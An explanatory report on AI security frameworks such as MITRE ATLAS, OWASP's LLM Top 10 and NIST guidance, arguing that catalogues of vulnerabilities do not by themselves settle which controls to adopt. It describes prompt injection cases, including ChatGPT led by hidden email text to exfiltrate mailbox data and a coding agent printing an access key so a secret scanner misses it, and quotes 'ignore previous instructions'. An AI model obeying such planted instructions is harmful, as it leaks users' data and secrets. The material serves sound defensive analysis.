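# Descriptive and defensive security frameworks for AI systems: why a taxonomy of vulnerabilities does not prescribe controls

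## Two kinds of security framework and the terms they use

Security frameworks for artificial intelligence are published documents that organisations use to understand how people attack AI systems and decide what to do about it. Government agencies, standards bodies and volunteer communities write them. Some are mainly catalogues of attacks and weaknesses, and others mainly list protective measures. The two kinds often cite each other and share much of their vocabulary, but each omits most of what the other contains.

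Two entries show the difference. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry *LLM Prompt Injection* describes an adversary who writes prompts that make a large language model (LLM, the kind of model behind chatbots) act in unintended ways. The adversary may type the prompt in directly, plant it in another source that the model will read, or have a user's action or a system event trigger it. Control AC-6, "least privilege", comes from SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes. According to the text reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, NIST tells organisations to give users, and "processes acting on behalf of users", only the access that their assigned tasks require. An AI system that reads and answers someone's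 email is such a process, and it needs access to the inbox but probably not the power to make payments.

MITRE's description of the attack doesn't include advice about permissions, and AC-6 doesn't mention prompt injection, so somebody has to connect the two and judge how well they match. Here the match is decent but partial, because tight permissions limit what a fooled system can do but don't stop an attacker from fooling it.

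### Vulnerability, threat, technique, risk, control

A small shop with a back-door latch that doesn't quite catch illustrates the basic terms. The latch is a *vulnerability*, a property of a system that an attacker can exploit. In everyday speech, the burglar who works the neighbourhood is the *threat*. Under the older NIST vocabulary in TaoSecurity's *Risk, Threat, and Vulnerability 101* (2005), the burglar is a "threat-source", and the threat is the potential for him to use that particular door.

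An *attack technique* is a described way of exploiting a vulnerability, such as sliding a plastic card between door and frame and then pushing. The description applies to any door with this kind of latch, which is why it is worth recording in a catalogue and why the catalogue contains nothing about this shop.

NIST defines *risk* as typically a function of the damage an event would do and the likelihood that it happens, in a definition quoted by ND-ISAC, an information-sharing body for the US defence industry. A jeweller on a street with regular burglaries runs a large risk with that latch, while a garden centre with the same latch and only gravel behind the door runs hardly any. The engineers' association IEEE similarly says that a vulnerability does no harm on its own, because harm also requires an attacker able to exploit it and a path by which to reach it. The latch on the back door may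 never matter, for example, if the door opens onto a courtyard with a locked gate.

A *control* is a technical or organisational measure that reduces a security risk. MITRE calls it a "mitigation", and the Center for Internet Security, which publishes a well-known list of controls, calls it a "safeguard". The shopkeeper could replace the latch, fit an alarm, or take the day's takings to the bank every evening. Only the new latch removes the vulnerability, but taking the money to the bank still reduces what a burglar can steal, much as least privilege limits the damage when an attacker fools an email assistant. Some risk remains whichever control the shopkeeper chooses, since a burglar can always break the window. NIST's online glossary calls this *residual risk*, the portion of risk that remains after an organisation has applied its security measures.

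Definitions of these terms vary. NIST's entry for *vulnerability* collects more than a dozen from the agency's publications and related ones. A narrow definition covers only errors, flaws or mistakes in computer software. A much wider one covers any characteristic of design, location or operation that leaves a system open to disruption or exploitation. The wider definition is the useful one for AI because when a language model obeys an instruction hidden in a web page, it is following instructions, as its makers trained it to do, and there is usually no faulty line of code to correct.

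### Prompt injection, data poisoning and AI agents

*Prompt injection* is an attack in which a language model treats text in its input as an instruction, against the intent of the system's operator. The attacker may be someone other than the user. One scenario comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer community that publishes free security guidance. In its GenAI Security Project's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, a user asks a model to summarise a web page that contains hidden instructions. The model follows them and inserts an image that links to an outside address, which leaks the user's private conversation.

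In *data poisoning*, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from so that the finished model misbehaves in a way the attacker wants, for instance by letting through any spam message that contains a certain phrase. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* classifies data poisoning as a development-time threat and prompt injection as an input threat, which reaches a system already in use. The difference matters in practice because a filter on what users type cannot undo what a model has already learned.

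An *AI agent* is a system in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as an email account, a database or a payment service. Injected text can make an agent take harmful actions, even if the same text would only make a chatbot say something foolish. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list of top risks for LLM applications, therefore argued in an announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) that defenders should assume AI will sometimes fail or be tricked, and should put enforceable limits on what it can access, decide and do.

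### Descriptive, defensive and process frameworks

A *descriptive framework* mainly classifies threats, attack techniques, vulnerabilities or risks. MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications are examples. A *defensive framework* mainly recommends or requires controls. One example is SP 800-53, which has 1,000 controls in 20 families, according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023).

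NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and ISO/IEC 42001, two of the best-known documents on AI risk, are *process frameworks* and fit neither description. They set out how to run risk management and leave the choice of controls to the user. The AI RMF arranges an organisation's work under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, sets requirements for how an organisation assigns responsibility for AI, assesses its risks, and reviews and improves its arrangements. It includes an annex of reference controls, but the organisation decides which apply and records its reasons. A company could follow either document conscientiously and still run an agent with far too many permissions if nobody raised the issue during the risk assessment.

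Ee and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared these approaches for developers of the most advanced models. They classed the AI RMF as a "functional" approach and valued its coverage of matters such as governance and insider security, which protect against unforeseen threats. But they thought users could find it hard to rank its activities or work out which threats those activities cover. A threat-based approach such as ATLAS helps defenders understand what attackers want and how they work, but it covers only adversaries, not accidents. The team also described a lifecycle approach, which assigns activities to each stage of development and can miss concerns that cut across stages. They recommended starting with the AI RMF, because it was the most detailed option available, and developing the other approaches alongside it.

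They also wanted an AI equivalent of SP 800-53's detailed controls, which none of the three supplied. Finding none in 2023, they asked NIST or an industry body to write one. NIST has since proposed a version of this, adapting SP 800-53 controls to five categories of AI use, including generative applications and both single-agent and multi-agent systems, according to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025).

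Few real documents are purely descriptive or purely defensive. ATLAS lists mitigations as well as attacks. One mitigation, which PromptRiskDB reprints, advises deployers to grant an AI agent only the permissions it needs, so the principle of least privilege also appears in a catalogue of attacks. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, every entry in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list covers the risk, some attack scenarios and mitigations. The OWASP AI Exchange combines description and defence most fully, with threats and controls side by side across more than 300 pages, and it is hard to say which is its main subject.

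So the labels describe only a document's main content. When it is unclear which label fits, it helps to look at how the document is organized. ATLAS arranges attacks by the adversary's aims and links mitigations to those attacks. SP 800-53 is arranged by control family, so a reader who starts from an attack has to search for the relevant entries. Even with the AI Exchange, which lists controls for each threat, readers have to carry out a risk analysis to select the threats and controls relevant to their own system.

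### Separate lists in ordinary cybersecurity

The division between descriptive and defensive frameworks is older than AI security. MITRE's descriptive frameworks include the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which lists types of software and hardware flaw that can lead to vulnerabilities, and ATT&CK, which catalogues what intruders do when they attack a network and provided the layout for ATLAS. NIST's entry for *weakness* quotes CWE's definition, a condition that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". For example, failing to check what a user types is a weakness, and the security hole this leaves in a particular company's login page is a vulnerability.

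The defensive frameworks include NIST's SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), and the CIS Controls from the Center for Internet Security. SP 800-53 is in its fifth revision and received a minor update in August 2025. These lists were developed separately from MITRE's and use different units and numbering, so the labels don't show which entries are related, and people had to map them to each other afterwards. For example, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-6* page records that least privilege (AC-6) protects against ATT&CK technique T1003, in which an intruder steals login credentials from an operating system.

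### The OWASP Top 10 and its companion standard

In web security, people have long treated a descriptive list as a defensive one. OWASP first published its Top 10, a list of the most serious risks to web applications, in 2003, and organisations have used it as a de facto standard ever since, though OWASP did not want this. It opens its guidance on using the Top 10 as a standard by calling the list "primarily an awareness document". For anyone who still wants to code or test against the list, OWASP calls it "the bare minimum and just a starting point".

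The OWASP Top 10 documents risks, and testers often cannot check for a risk. One category in the 2021 edition is "insecure design", which OWASP considers beyond the scope of most forms of testing. Logging is also hard to test. A scanning tool can detect that an application keeps no logs, but it may be unable to determine whether existing logs capture the security breaches that matter. A penetration tester, whom a company hires to attack its own systems, may learn only that the attack set off a response in a test environment, which staff rarely monitor as closely as the real one. OWASP says that to find out whether the logging works, an assessor has to interview people and sample their past responses to incidents. It therefore calls claims that a tool covers the whole Top 10 untrue and discourages vendors from making them.

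OWASP wrote a separate document for verification, the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS). According to arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*, the standard's 17 chapters together define what it means for a web application to be secure. Its individual requirements are much narrower than the Top 10's categories. Under requirement 1.2.5 in version 5.0.0, which OWASP uses as a sample, the reviewer must verify that the application protects against command injection, an attack that passes commands to the operating system through an application's inputs. The reviewer must also verify that calls to the operating system either use parameterised queries (which keep the command apart from the user's data) or encode the output for the command line. An application can fail this requirement, but it is much less clear how one would fail the Top 10 category "insecure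 design". OWASP's guidance covers eleven uses, from training to supply-chain security, and recommends the Top 10 without reservation only for awareness. It recommends the ASVS without reservation for nine of the others.

People kept using the OWASP Top 10 as a standard despite warnings against it. Andrew van der Stock, who wrote the 2007 edition, told Pivot Point Security (2020) that he had put a notice at the front asking people not to do this. He blamed the format, saying that a list of ten things is so approachable that readers conclude they need to do nothing else. OWASP (2017) acknowledged that the list had become the de facto standard and worded that edition's recommendations so that they could be tested, but still pointed large organisations to the ASVS "if a true standard is required".

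That compromise did not last. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), a penetration tester's review, notes that OWASP no longer claims the list is testable and that half of its categories now cover more than 30 CWE weaknesses each. NVISO considers it ill-advised to order a penetration test "according to the Top 10", though buyers may well continue to do so. MITRE's *Weaknesses in OWASP Top Ten RC1 (2025)*, a page on a draft of the same edition, still presents the list to software customers as a way to ask developers to meet minimum expectations for secure code. This shows that OWASP itself thought the list was the wrong tool for verification and struggled to persuade others, but not that firms relying on the Top 10 suffered more breaches than firms using the ASVS.

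OWASP now makes a similar division for AI. The OWASP AI Exchange directs readers who want quick awareness to the LLM Top 10, warning that the list is deliberately incomplete, and directs those who want to assess or audit an application to a separate AI Security Verification Standard. In a September 2026 announcement, the OWASP GenAI Security Project released its new LLM Top 10 and took over the Agent Control Standard, a donated standard for enforcing limits on agents while they run.

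## What AI threat taxonomies record and what critics find missing

The best-known catalogues of AI threats differ in which evidence their compilers accept, how they sort the entries and what they write under each one. These differences are much of the reason that defenders find some catalogues easier to act on than others.

### Evidence and sorting

Some taxonomies start from reported incidents. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) derives 29 groups of AI vulnerabilities from more than 1,200 incidents, drawing on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that failed in use. This method picks up accidents as well as attacks, but it misses attacks that nobody has reported. MITRE's ATLAS also includes attacks that only researchers have carried out. Before 2026, OWASP based every edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on practitioners' judgement of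 which risks mattered most.

Taxonomies can also differ in how they classify the same attack. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) mainly sorts attacks by what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given moment, and it puts prompt injection under "Execution", the aim of getting hostile code to run. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) also sorts attacks by the attacker's aim but puts prompt injection under "Goal Hijacking". It sorts harmful content separately, by type of harm, into 25 categories such as scams, self-harm and financial harm. The OWASP AI Exchange sorts threats by when in a system's life they arise. OWASP's Top 10 mostly sorts by what is wrong with the application, so prompt injection has its own category.

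Sorting by the attacker's aim suits people who reconstruct or rehearse attacks, because an attacker usually pursues several aims in a row. It is less useful to the developer who has to fix the application. "Execution", for example, includes both a poisoned model file and a line of white text in an email, which a developer would handle in completely different ways.

### Prompt injection in ATLAS

The July 2026 release of ATLAS has 16 tactics, MITRE's word for an attacker's immediate aims, ordered from Reconnaissance to Impact. Fourteen have a counterpart in ATT&CK, the older catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks. The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access means gaining the ability to query or inspect a model, and AI Attack Staging means preparing the attack, for example by training a stand-in model to practise on. MITRE warns that attackers can do some of this preparation offline,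 where defenders have little chance of interfering.

Techniques are the level below tactics. Each technique entry has a number, a name, a description, dates, a maturity label and the kinds of system it applies to (predictive, generative or agentic AI, or enterprise systems in general). Many also give the matching ATT&CK technique's number. The entries have no field for severity, likelihood or the cost of a countermeasure. Separate records link a technique to the tactics it serves, the mitigations that apply to it and case studies in which someone used it.

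MITRE lists prompt injection (AML.T0051), which has three sub-techniques, under the Execution tactic. The fit is slightly awkward because the attacker supplies ordinary text and may not run any code. MITRE can list a technique under more than one tactic when a single tactic would be misleading. For instance, it lists jailbreaking under both Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation.

ATLAS's case studies are probably its most useful part for a defender who wants to understand prompt injection. In one, researchers attacked ChatGPT through a user's connected services by sending an email or supplying a document, with instructions hidden by tricks such as white text on a white background. ChatGPT read the instructions and altered its own stored memories so that it would retain sensitive information and follow the attacker's instructions in later conversations. It then searched the user's mailbox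 and contacts. It sent the data out by opening a series of web addresses that the researchers controlled, each encoding one character and its position. The researchers reconstructed the text from the requests to their server.

MITRE adds that those requests came from OpenAI's infrastructure, not from the victim's computer or company network. A firm that relied on monitoring its own outgoing traffic would have missed them, which matters when deciding whether to buy a tool for that purpose.

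A second case study concerns Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent when someone opens an issue or posts a comment on GitHub. In a lab setup, researchers found that the agent's shell commands could run in an isolated environment with secrets removed, but its built-in file-reading tool ran outside that environment. When they posted a request worded as a compliance review, Claude used the file-reading tool to fetch an access key and printed it without its usual prefix, so GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets did not recognise it.

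For each step of a case study, MITRE records the technique, the tactic and the step it leads to. A defender who wants to know how to break the chain has to follow the links from each technique to its mitigations. These links vary a lot in quality. The mitigation for hardening models has links to eight techniques and sub-techniques, and six of them have the same one-sentence explanation, that hardened models are more robust to adversarial inputs, which is true more or less by definition. One link for access control reads, in full, "Access controls can prevent exfiltration." Under the advice to release fewer model files and datasets, the only explanation given for data poisoning is that published datasets can be a target, which describes the attack.

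Other links contain real instructions. To stop attackers from learning about a model by studying its outputs, MITRE suggests showing fewer results, using less specific output categories, adding random smoothing or reducing the precision of the numbers. For stolen accounts, it advises restricting model registries and training data to approved identities, so that a thief gets only what the account's owner was explicitly allowed to use. The mitigation for limiting queries applies to 16 techniques and sub-techniques, from copying a model to running up its owner's computing bill, but MITRE never suggests a limit. This is understandable, because a bank's fraud model and a public chatbot would need very different limits, but it leaves the engineer with the difficult job of choosing one.

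The maturity label has the values "Feasible", "Demonstrated" and "Realized". *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) states that the new filter for this label is meant to help users prioritise between emerging and mature threats. The help is limited, because defending against a thoroughly proven attack can still be a poor use of a particular company's money. For example, "Acquire Public AI Artifacts" has the top label, "Realized", but consists largely of downloading publicly available models and datasets.

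ATLAS is also growing quickly. Cunningham and Dotter describe a project begun in 2024 in which firms such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase helped MITRE add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 20 case studies and more than 10 mitigations. One mitigation can cover many techniques, so the smaller number of mitigations does not show that defence is falling behind. But MITRE now publishes updates monthly, so a team that mapped its controls to ATLAS last year will have to keep rechecking the mapping.

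### NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning

The 2025 edition of NIST's AI 100-2 is a taxonomy of *adversarial machine learning*, the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data. Chang and colleagues say it organises attacks by phase and by type, including evasion (inputs that fool a trained model), poisoning, privacy attacks and model theft. They credit NIST with defining technical terms consistently and outlining mitigation strategies. NIST says its terms and definitions are not meant to be exhaustive.

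AI 100-2 is closer to a technical reference than to a record of intrusions. It precisely distinguishes evasion from poisoning and outlines the defences researchers have tried against each. Chang and colleagues find it less detailed on operations and governance, such as how to fit those defences into a live system.

NIST's generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework also covers prompt injection, but with more focus on management. A security team using NIST's material on one attack may therefore need to consult at least two documents written for different readers.

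### The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026

OWASP's list is much shorter and is for people who build and secure applications. OWASP (2026) promises "actionable mitigations" in the new edition, dated August 2026. Its ten entries are, in order, prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply-chain risks, poisoning of data or models, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of context that users are not meant to see, weaknesses in embeddings (the numerical form in which applications store text for searching), and improper handling of a model's output.

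According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's central advice on prompt injection is to assume that someone will eventually fool the model and to limit what the model can do. Steve Wilson, the founder of the OWASP list, recommends the same for AI in general. The advice is needed because a language model takes in instructions and data through the same channel. Jason Soroko, a fellow at the security company Sectigo, told ReversingLabs that there is no equivalent of a parameterised query to keep the two apart, so every mitigation reduces the probability of an attack, but not to zero. Wilson recalled that three years earlier the community had thought of prompt injection as something like SQL injection, a database attack that careful programmers can largely avoid, but he now regards prompt injection as unavoidable.

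Several other entries are partly names for missing controls, so it isn't surprising that readers find them easier to act on than a list of attackers' aims. OWASP attributes excessive agency, where a model can take damaging actions, to too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy, and it advises teams to give the model fewer, simpler tools and narrower permissions. Unbounded consumption happens when nothing adequately limits the resources an application uses, and OWASP's advice includes quotas. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the new edition also recommends spending caps and circuit breakers that stop a runaway agent. Somebody still has to decide how many permissions are too many for a given system.

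People who agree on a taxonomy entry can still disagree about the remedy. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that reducing an AI system's agency would also limit its ability to find and repair its own security gaps. He would focus on detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. OWASP's advice to limit agency seems safer for an agent that already has access to payments or customer records, because a team can set permissions today, while self-repair depends on the same model that an attacker may have manipulated.

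### How OWASP weighed votes against incidents

The 2026 edition is the first in which OWASP checked its practitioners' opinions against recorded incidents. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It built classifiers to process them, and 6,639, about 86%, had enough detail to categorize. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

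Suppose, as an invented example, that the vote and the incident data each give a risk a score out of 100. A risk with 100 from the vote and 20 from the incidents would score 80 overall. A risk with 60 from the vote and 100 from the incidents would score 70 and rank lower, despite doing far more recorded damage. The project leaders wanted roughly this effect. They argued that one noisy year of data should be able to move an entry when the vote and the data differ widely, but not rewrite the list. That is a good reason to give the vote more weight, but it would justify a weight of one-third for the incidents about as well as one-quarter.

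The choice mattered most for prompt injection, which would have dropped out of the top ten if ranked on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation that teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach a public database and the incident count understates the risk.

This could well be right, but the low count could also have other explanations. Victims may not notice an injection or may not report it. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in particular products, and often no such flaw is involved when a model obeys a hidden instruction. Attackers may also have done less with prompt injection so far than security professionals expected. The incident data don't show which of these explanations apply, and only some of them support keeping prompt injection in first place. Comparing incident rates at firms with strong and weak defences would be more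 informative than the total.

Misinformation shows the opposite pattern, with Invicti reporting that it ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record, the widest gap on the list. It rose only from ninth to seventh. OWASP says it rose because a confident wrong answer now often leads straight to a tool call or a decision, so it does more damage than it did when a person read it in a chat window first. The source of the data probably matters here too, since a database of AI harms will contain many cases of chatbots giving false information, most of which involve no attacker. A security team could reasonably rank misinformation lower than a hospital's safety officer would, even if both had the facts right.

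A fall in rank on OWASP's list of ten does not show that a risk has shrunk. Improper output handling, which covers applications that pass a model's output to other software without checking it, fell from fifth to tenth while OWASP widened the entry's scope. Advait Patel, who created the OWASP tool DockSec, told ReversingLabs that the entry fell because those above it had become more urgent.

### The complaint about missing countermeasures

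The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open, with contributors from companies including Google, Amazon, IBM and Anthropic. Its July 2025 paper, *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems*, reviews the main frameworks from the defender's point of view and argues that the most pressing problem is the gap between frameworks and implementation. It says that ATLAS documents attacks well but lacks the countermeasures that make D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, valuable for ordinary security. Defenders therefore understand the attack patterns but struggle to turn them into protection.

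CoSAI makes similar complaints about other documents. It says that organisations that follow NIST know which risks they face but often struggle to mitigate them, and that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of more than 1,000 AI risks, gives defenders little practical guidance. It also objects to the gap between documents written for boards, with advice such as "establish AI governance", and documents written for engineers, with instructions about manipulating arrays of numbers, because security teams have to improvise everything in between.

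Five months later, Chang and colleagues at Cisco wrote that ATLAS "does not prescribe controls or governance practices" and that organisations must therefore combine it with other frameworks. The two reviews are not independent, because a Cisco employee co-led the CoSAI group that wrote the first and another contributed to it.

Cisco has a commercial interest in its comparison of AI security frameworks, because it sells AI security products and was introducing its own framework. The comparison scores Cisco's framework and four groups of existing ones on seven dimensions, such as supply chain and content safety. Cisco's gets a "Yes" on all seven. ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's lists get one "Yes" each, and other companies' guidelines get none. Cisco chose the dimensions, and they closely match its framework's design goals, so the table mostly shows what Cisco set out to build.

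Some of the scores also look harsh. ATLAS gets a "No" for coverage of multiple agents and tools, but a "Partial" would have been fairer. In October 2025, two months before Cisco's report, MITRE added a tactic called Lateral Movement. MITRE's description of it specifically identifies AI agents as valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

ATLAS lists mitigations and links them to techniques, so the claim that it lacks countermeasures is literally false. MITRE has added more than ten mitigations since 2024, some perhaps after CoSAI wrote. NIST's taxonomy also outlines mitigations. A narrower criticism is still valid, that the mitigations often lack the detail someone would need to implement them, and the links quoted above support it. Counting the links would overstate how helpful ATLAS is, because "Access controls can prevent exfiltration" would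 count as much as a specific instruction about model registries.

Cisco's word "prescribe" is more accurate, because MITRE doesn't require any action or say which mitigations a given system needs. But this describes the purpose of ATLAS, and it is a criticism only if people expect a catalogue of attacks to serve as a catalogue of controls. Cisco's framework has a similar limitation. At its release it consisted mainly of 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques, 112 sub-techniques and 25 categories of harmful content, and Cisco said it intended to publish best practices and mitigation techniques later.

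The two reviews disagree about OWASP's list. CoSAI says the Top 10 for LLMs succeeds because it puts actionable guidance ahead of complete coverage, and that organisations can use it to address prompt injection and excessive agency immediately. Chang and colleagues grant that it helps teams design controls, but call it "difficult to operationalize from a mitigating controls perspective". Both reviews discuss editions before 2026. CoSAI's view seems closer to the truth for a developer with one application to fix, who can act on advice to remove unneeded tools right away. Chang and colleagues' view makes more sense for a large company that needs to know which of its several hundred existing controls already cover the risk. The 2026 edition partly meets that need with an appendix that maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and the AI Controls Matrix of the Cloud Security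 Alliance, an industry body.

Even CoSAI finds the gap hard to close. Its advice on responding to incidents is concrete. When a model starts to leak sensitive data, it recommends that teams slow down access to the model, filter its outputs for sensitive patterns, and keep the prompts and responses for investigators. But some of its other advice is as general as the board-level documents it criticises, such as telling organisations to develop "risk appetite frameworks" and to "establish clear accountability for AI-driven decisions".

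### The complaint about ranking

Muhammad and colleagues say the field lacks a way to prioritise the risks it knows about. Ordinary cybersecurity has had scoring systems for years, such as CVSS, which rates the severity of a software vulnerability. For AI, they say, ATLAS and OWASP's list offer "only partial visibility", and nobody can say whether a chatbot that invents facts is more dangerous than a recommendation system whose accuracy has drifted. They call NIST's AI Risk Management Framework "fundamentally descriptive" because it includes no method for calculating or comparing risks.

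One proposed score starts with the likelihood of a failure multiplied by its impact, adjusted so that severe outcomes count disproportionately more. The assessor then modifies the result for the setting, applicable regulation, the system's technical exposure, deployment conditions and the risk remaining after mitigation. Finally, a simulation runs the calculation many times with different inputs to show how much the score could vary and how bad the worst cases might be.

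The complaint is fair to ATLAS, whose maturity label records how well established an attack is, not the damage it would do to a particular organisation. It is less fair to OWASP, which has always ranked its risks, though a particular team can't work out its own priorities from a single ranking for all LLM applications. Every layer of the proposed remedy requires someone to supply numbers, and the likelihoods of many AI failures are guesses, so the final score may look much more precise than it is. The paper is also careless about one of its main targets, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which has four functions. The paper lists four in one passage but five in another, where "Monitor" and "Document" replace "Govern".

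Even a reliable score would order the vulnerabilities without saying what to do about the one at the top.

### What a shared vocabulary is good for

Much of a taxonomy's value has little to do with choosing controls. If two companies both call an attack AML.T0051, they can share information about it without first checking that they mean the same thing. Despite their criticism, Chang and colleagues say that ATLAS supports threat modelling, security evaluation and *red-teaming*, in which testers act as attackers. They also propose adding AI attacks to STIX and TAXII, the standard format and delivery method that organisations already use to share information about cyber threats. This would require the participants to agree on names for the attacks.

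Defenders can also use threat taxonomies to rehearse attacks. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE's project produced guidance and initial scripts for imitating attacks on AI systems, including prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. MITRE plans to connect these to Caldera, its tool for running simulated intrusions. A team that runs such a script learns whether its existing controls stop the attack, which is often more useful than further written advice on mitigation.

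The benefit shrinks as the number of vocabularies grows. CoSAI complains that teams lose time reconciling NIST's terms with MITRE's when they could be building defences, and it calls for frameworks to converge. Cisco then published another framework with its own numbering, though it presented the framework as a way to unify the others. Prompt injection is now AML.T0051 in MITRE's framework and LLM01 in OWASP's. In Cisco's, it is AITech-1.1 if the attacker types the text in and AITech-1.2 if the attacker plants it somewhere the model will read.

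### How much difficulty practitioners have

CoSAI relies on its contributors' judgement for the claim that defenders understand attacks but struggle to protect against them. Its paper reports no survey, interviews or tests, though the claim sounds plausible and the people who make it work in the field. Chang and colleagues do cite a survey, Cisco's own AI Readiness Index for 2025, in which only 29% of companies said they were fully equipped against AI threats. That figure measures companies' confidence. The other 71% may lack staff or money, may have started using AI only recently, or may be reluctant to say "fully", and none of these reasons would point to a fault in ATLAS.

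The OWASP GenAI Security Project reports more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 list in its first 48 hours. This suggests that many people want guidance, but it doesn't show whether they could use what they found. A better test would give several security teams the same application and a different document each, such as the ATLAS or OWASP entries for prompt injection, then compare the controls they chose and how well those controls withstood an attack.

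## Why a listed vulnerability does not settle which control to adopt

Suppose a security team reads the ATLAS entry on prompt injection and believes all of it. The team now knows that attackers can make language models follow planted instructions. It still has to decide whether its own email assistant should wait for a person to approve every outgoing message. To get from the general fact about attacks to that particular control, the team needs five more premises:

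1. Attackers can reach the vulnerability in this system.
2. The expected harm is more than the system's owner is willing to accept.
3. The control would reduce that harm in this system.
4. The control is worth its cost, compared with the alternatives.
5. Someone has the authority and the technical access to install it.

Exposure, effectiveness and authority are questions of fact, although the facts can be hard to establish. The premises about acceptable harm and cost mix facts with value judgements, so two teams with the same information can reasonably reach different decisions.

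### Exposure

Software suppliers already have a standard way to tell customers that a known vulnerability does not affect a product. *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), from a working group facilitated by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists five reasons they can give. The product may not contain the vulnerable component, may contain the component without the vulnerable code, or may contain the code but never run it. An attacker may be unable to influence what the code does, or a protection inside the product may already block the attack. For example, programs that used the OpenSSL library only to generate random numbers were safe from Heartbleed, a flaw in a different part of the library.

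All five reasons are facts about one product, so nobody can learn them from a general list of vulnerabilities. CISA also acknowledges that each statement covers only one known vulnerability, while many attackers chain several together.

Practically every language model is vulnerable to prompt injection, so exposure depends mostly on whose text reaches the model. An assistant that reads email from anyone is much more exposed than one that only summarises documents written by the firm's own staff, at least until an outsider takes over an employee's account.

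A long dispute about Ray, software for running AI workloads across many computers, is largely about network exposure. According to *CVE-2023-48022* (NVD, 2023), a record in NIST's National Vulnerability Database, a remote attacker can run any code on two versions of Ray through its job submission interface. The record is labeled "Disputed". Anyscale, the company behind Ray, calls the report irrelevant because its documentation says that Ray is not for use outside a strictly controlled network.

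Both sides could be right about the software and still disagree about the danger, because customers don't always follow the documentation. Researchers at the security company Oligo told TechTarget that they had observed around 500 exposed internet addresses, and said they had discovered thousands of compromised Ray servers. A company that uses Ray therefore needs to check where its own servers are on the network, which matters more to its decision than which side is right about the label.

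### Expected harm and what the owner accepts

Published severity scores are only a starting point for estimating harm. NVD gives almost all known vulnerabilities a CVSS "base score" for their innate characteristics. It does not supply "environmental" scores, which reflect the effect on a particular organisation, but it offers a calculator that organisations can use to work them out.

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) similarly argues that an engineer can use ATLAS to identify a membership inference attack, but existing frameworks give no guidance on estimating the probable financial loss from it. Such an attack reveals whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. That discloses a diagnosis if the model was trained on the records of an HIV clinic's patients, but only that the person watches films if it was trained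 on those of a film service's customers.

An estimate of loss, however rough, is a factual claim, but how much loss is too much is a value judgement. NIST leaves that judgement to the organisation. Its AI Risk Management Framework can help users prioritise risks but "does not prescribe risk tolerance", by which NIST means readiness to bear risk in pursuit of one's objectives. A start-up might accept a chance of losing $200,000 that a hospital would refuse, even if both have the facts right.

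That judgement can rule out a whole product. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that a system may not be a good use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the residual risk of prompt injection.

### Whether the control works in this system

CISA warns that a mitigation that defeats a vulnerability in one piece of software may fail in another. For example, the remedies for SQL injection don't carry over to language models. David C is also wary of filters that block known bad phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can rephrase them in endless ways.

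Like OWASP, he prefers to limit what a fooled model can do. He likes the rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an assistant that reads mail from strangers could not use privileged tools.

Even this sensible rule doesn't help every system. David C also describes recruitment software that uses a language model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line of text telling the model to approve the application. This attack works even if the model has no tools, because the false score is itself the harm. Removing the model's access to email would therefore not help, but having a recruiter read the shortlisted CVs might help a great deal.

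Good evidence of a control's effect comes from tests and incident records, not from how relevant the control sounds to an attack.

### Cost and the alternatives

Defences against prompt injection often make an agent slower, more expensive or less useful. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 41 of them and finds that 33 need extra computation and 34 cannot handle "context-dependent" tasks, because they make the agent follow only the user's prompt and ignore instructions from other sources, even those the user has authorised. An office assistant with such a defence could not carry out a request like "do what Maria asks in her last email", which would be a serious loss. Involving a person can make some of these tasks possible, but then the agent is no longer fully automatic.

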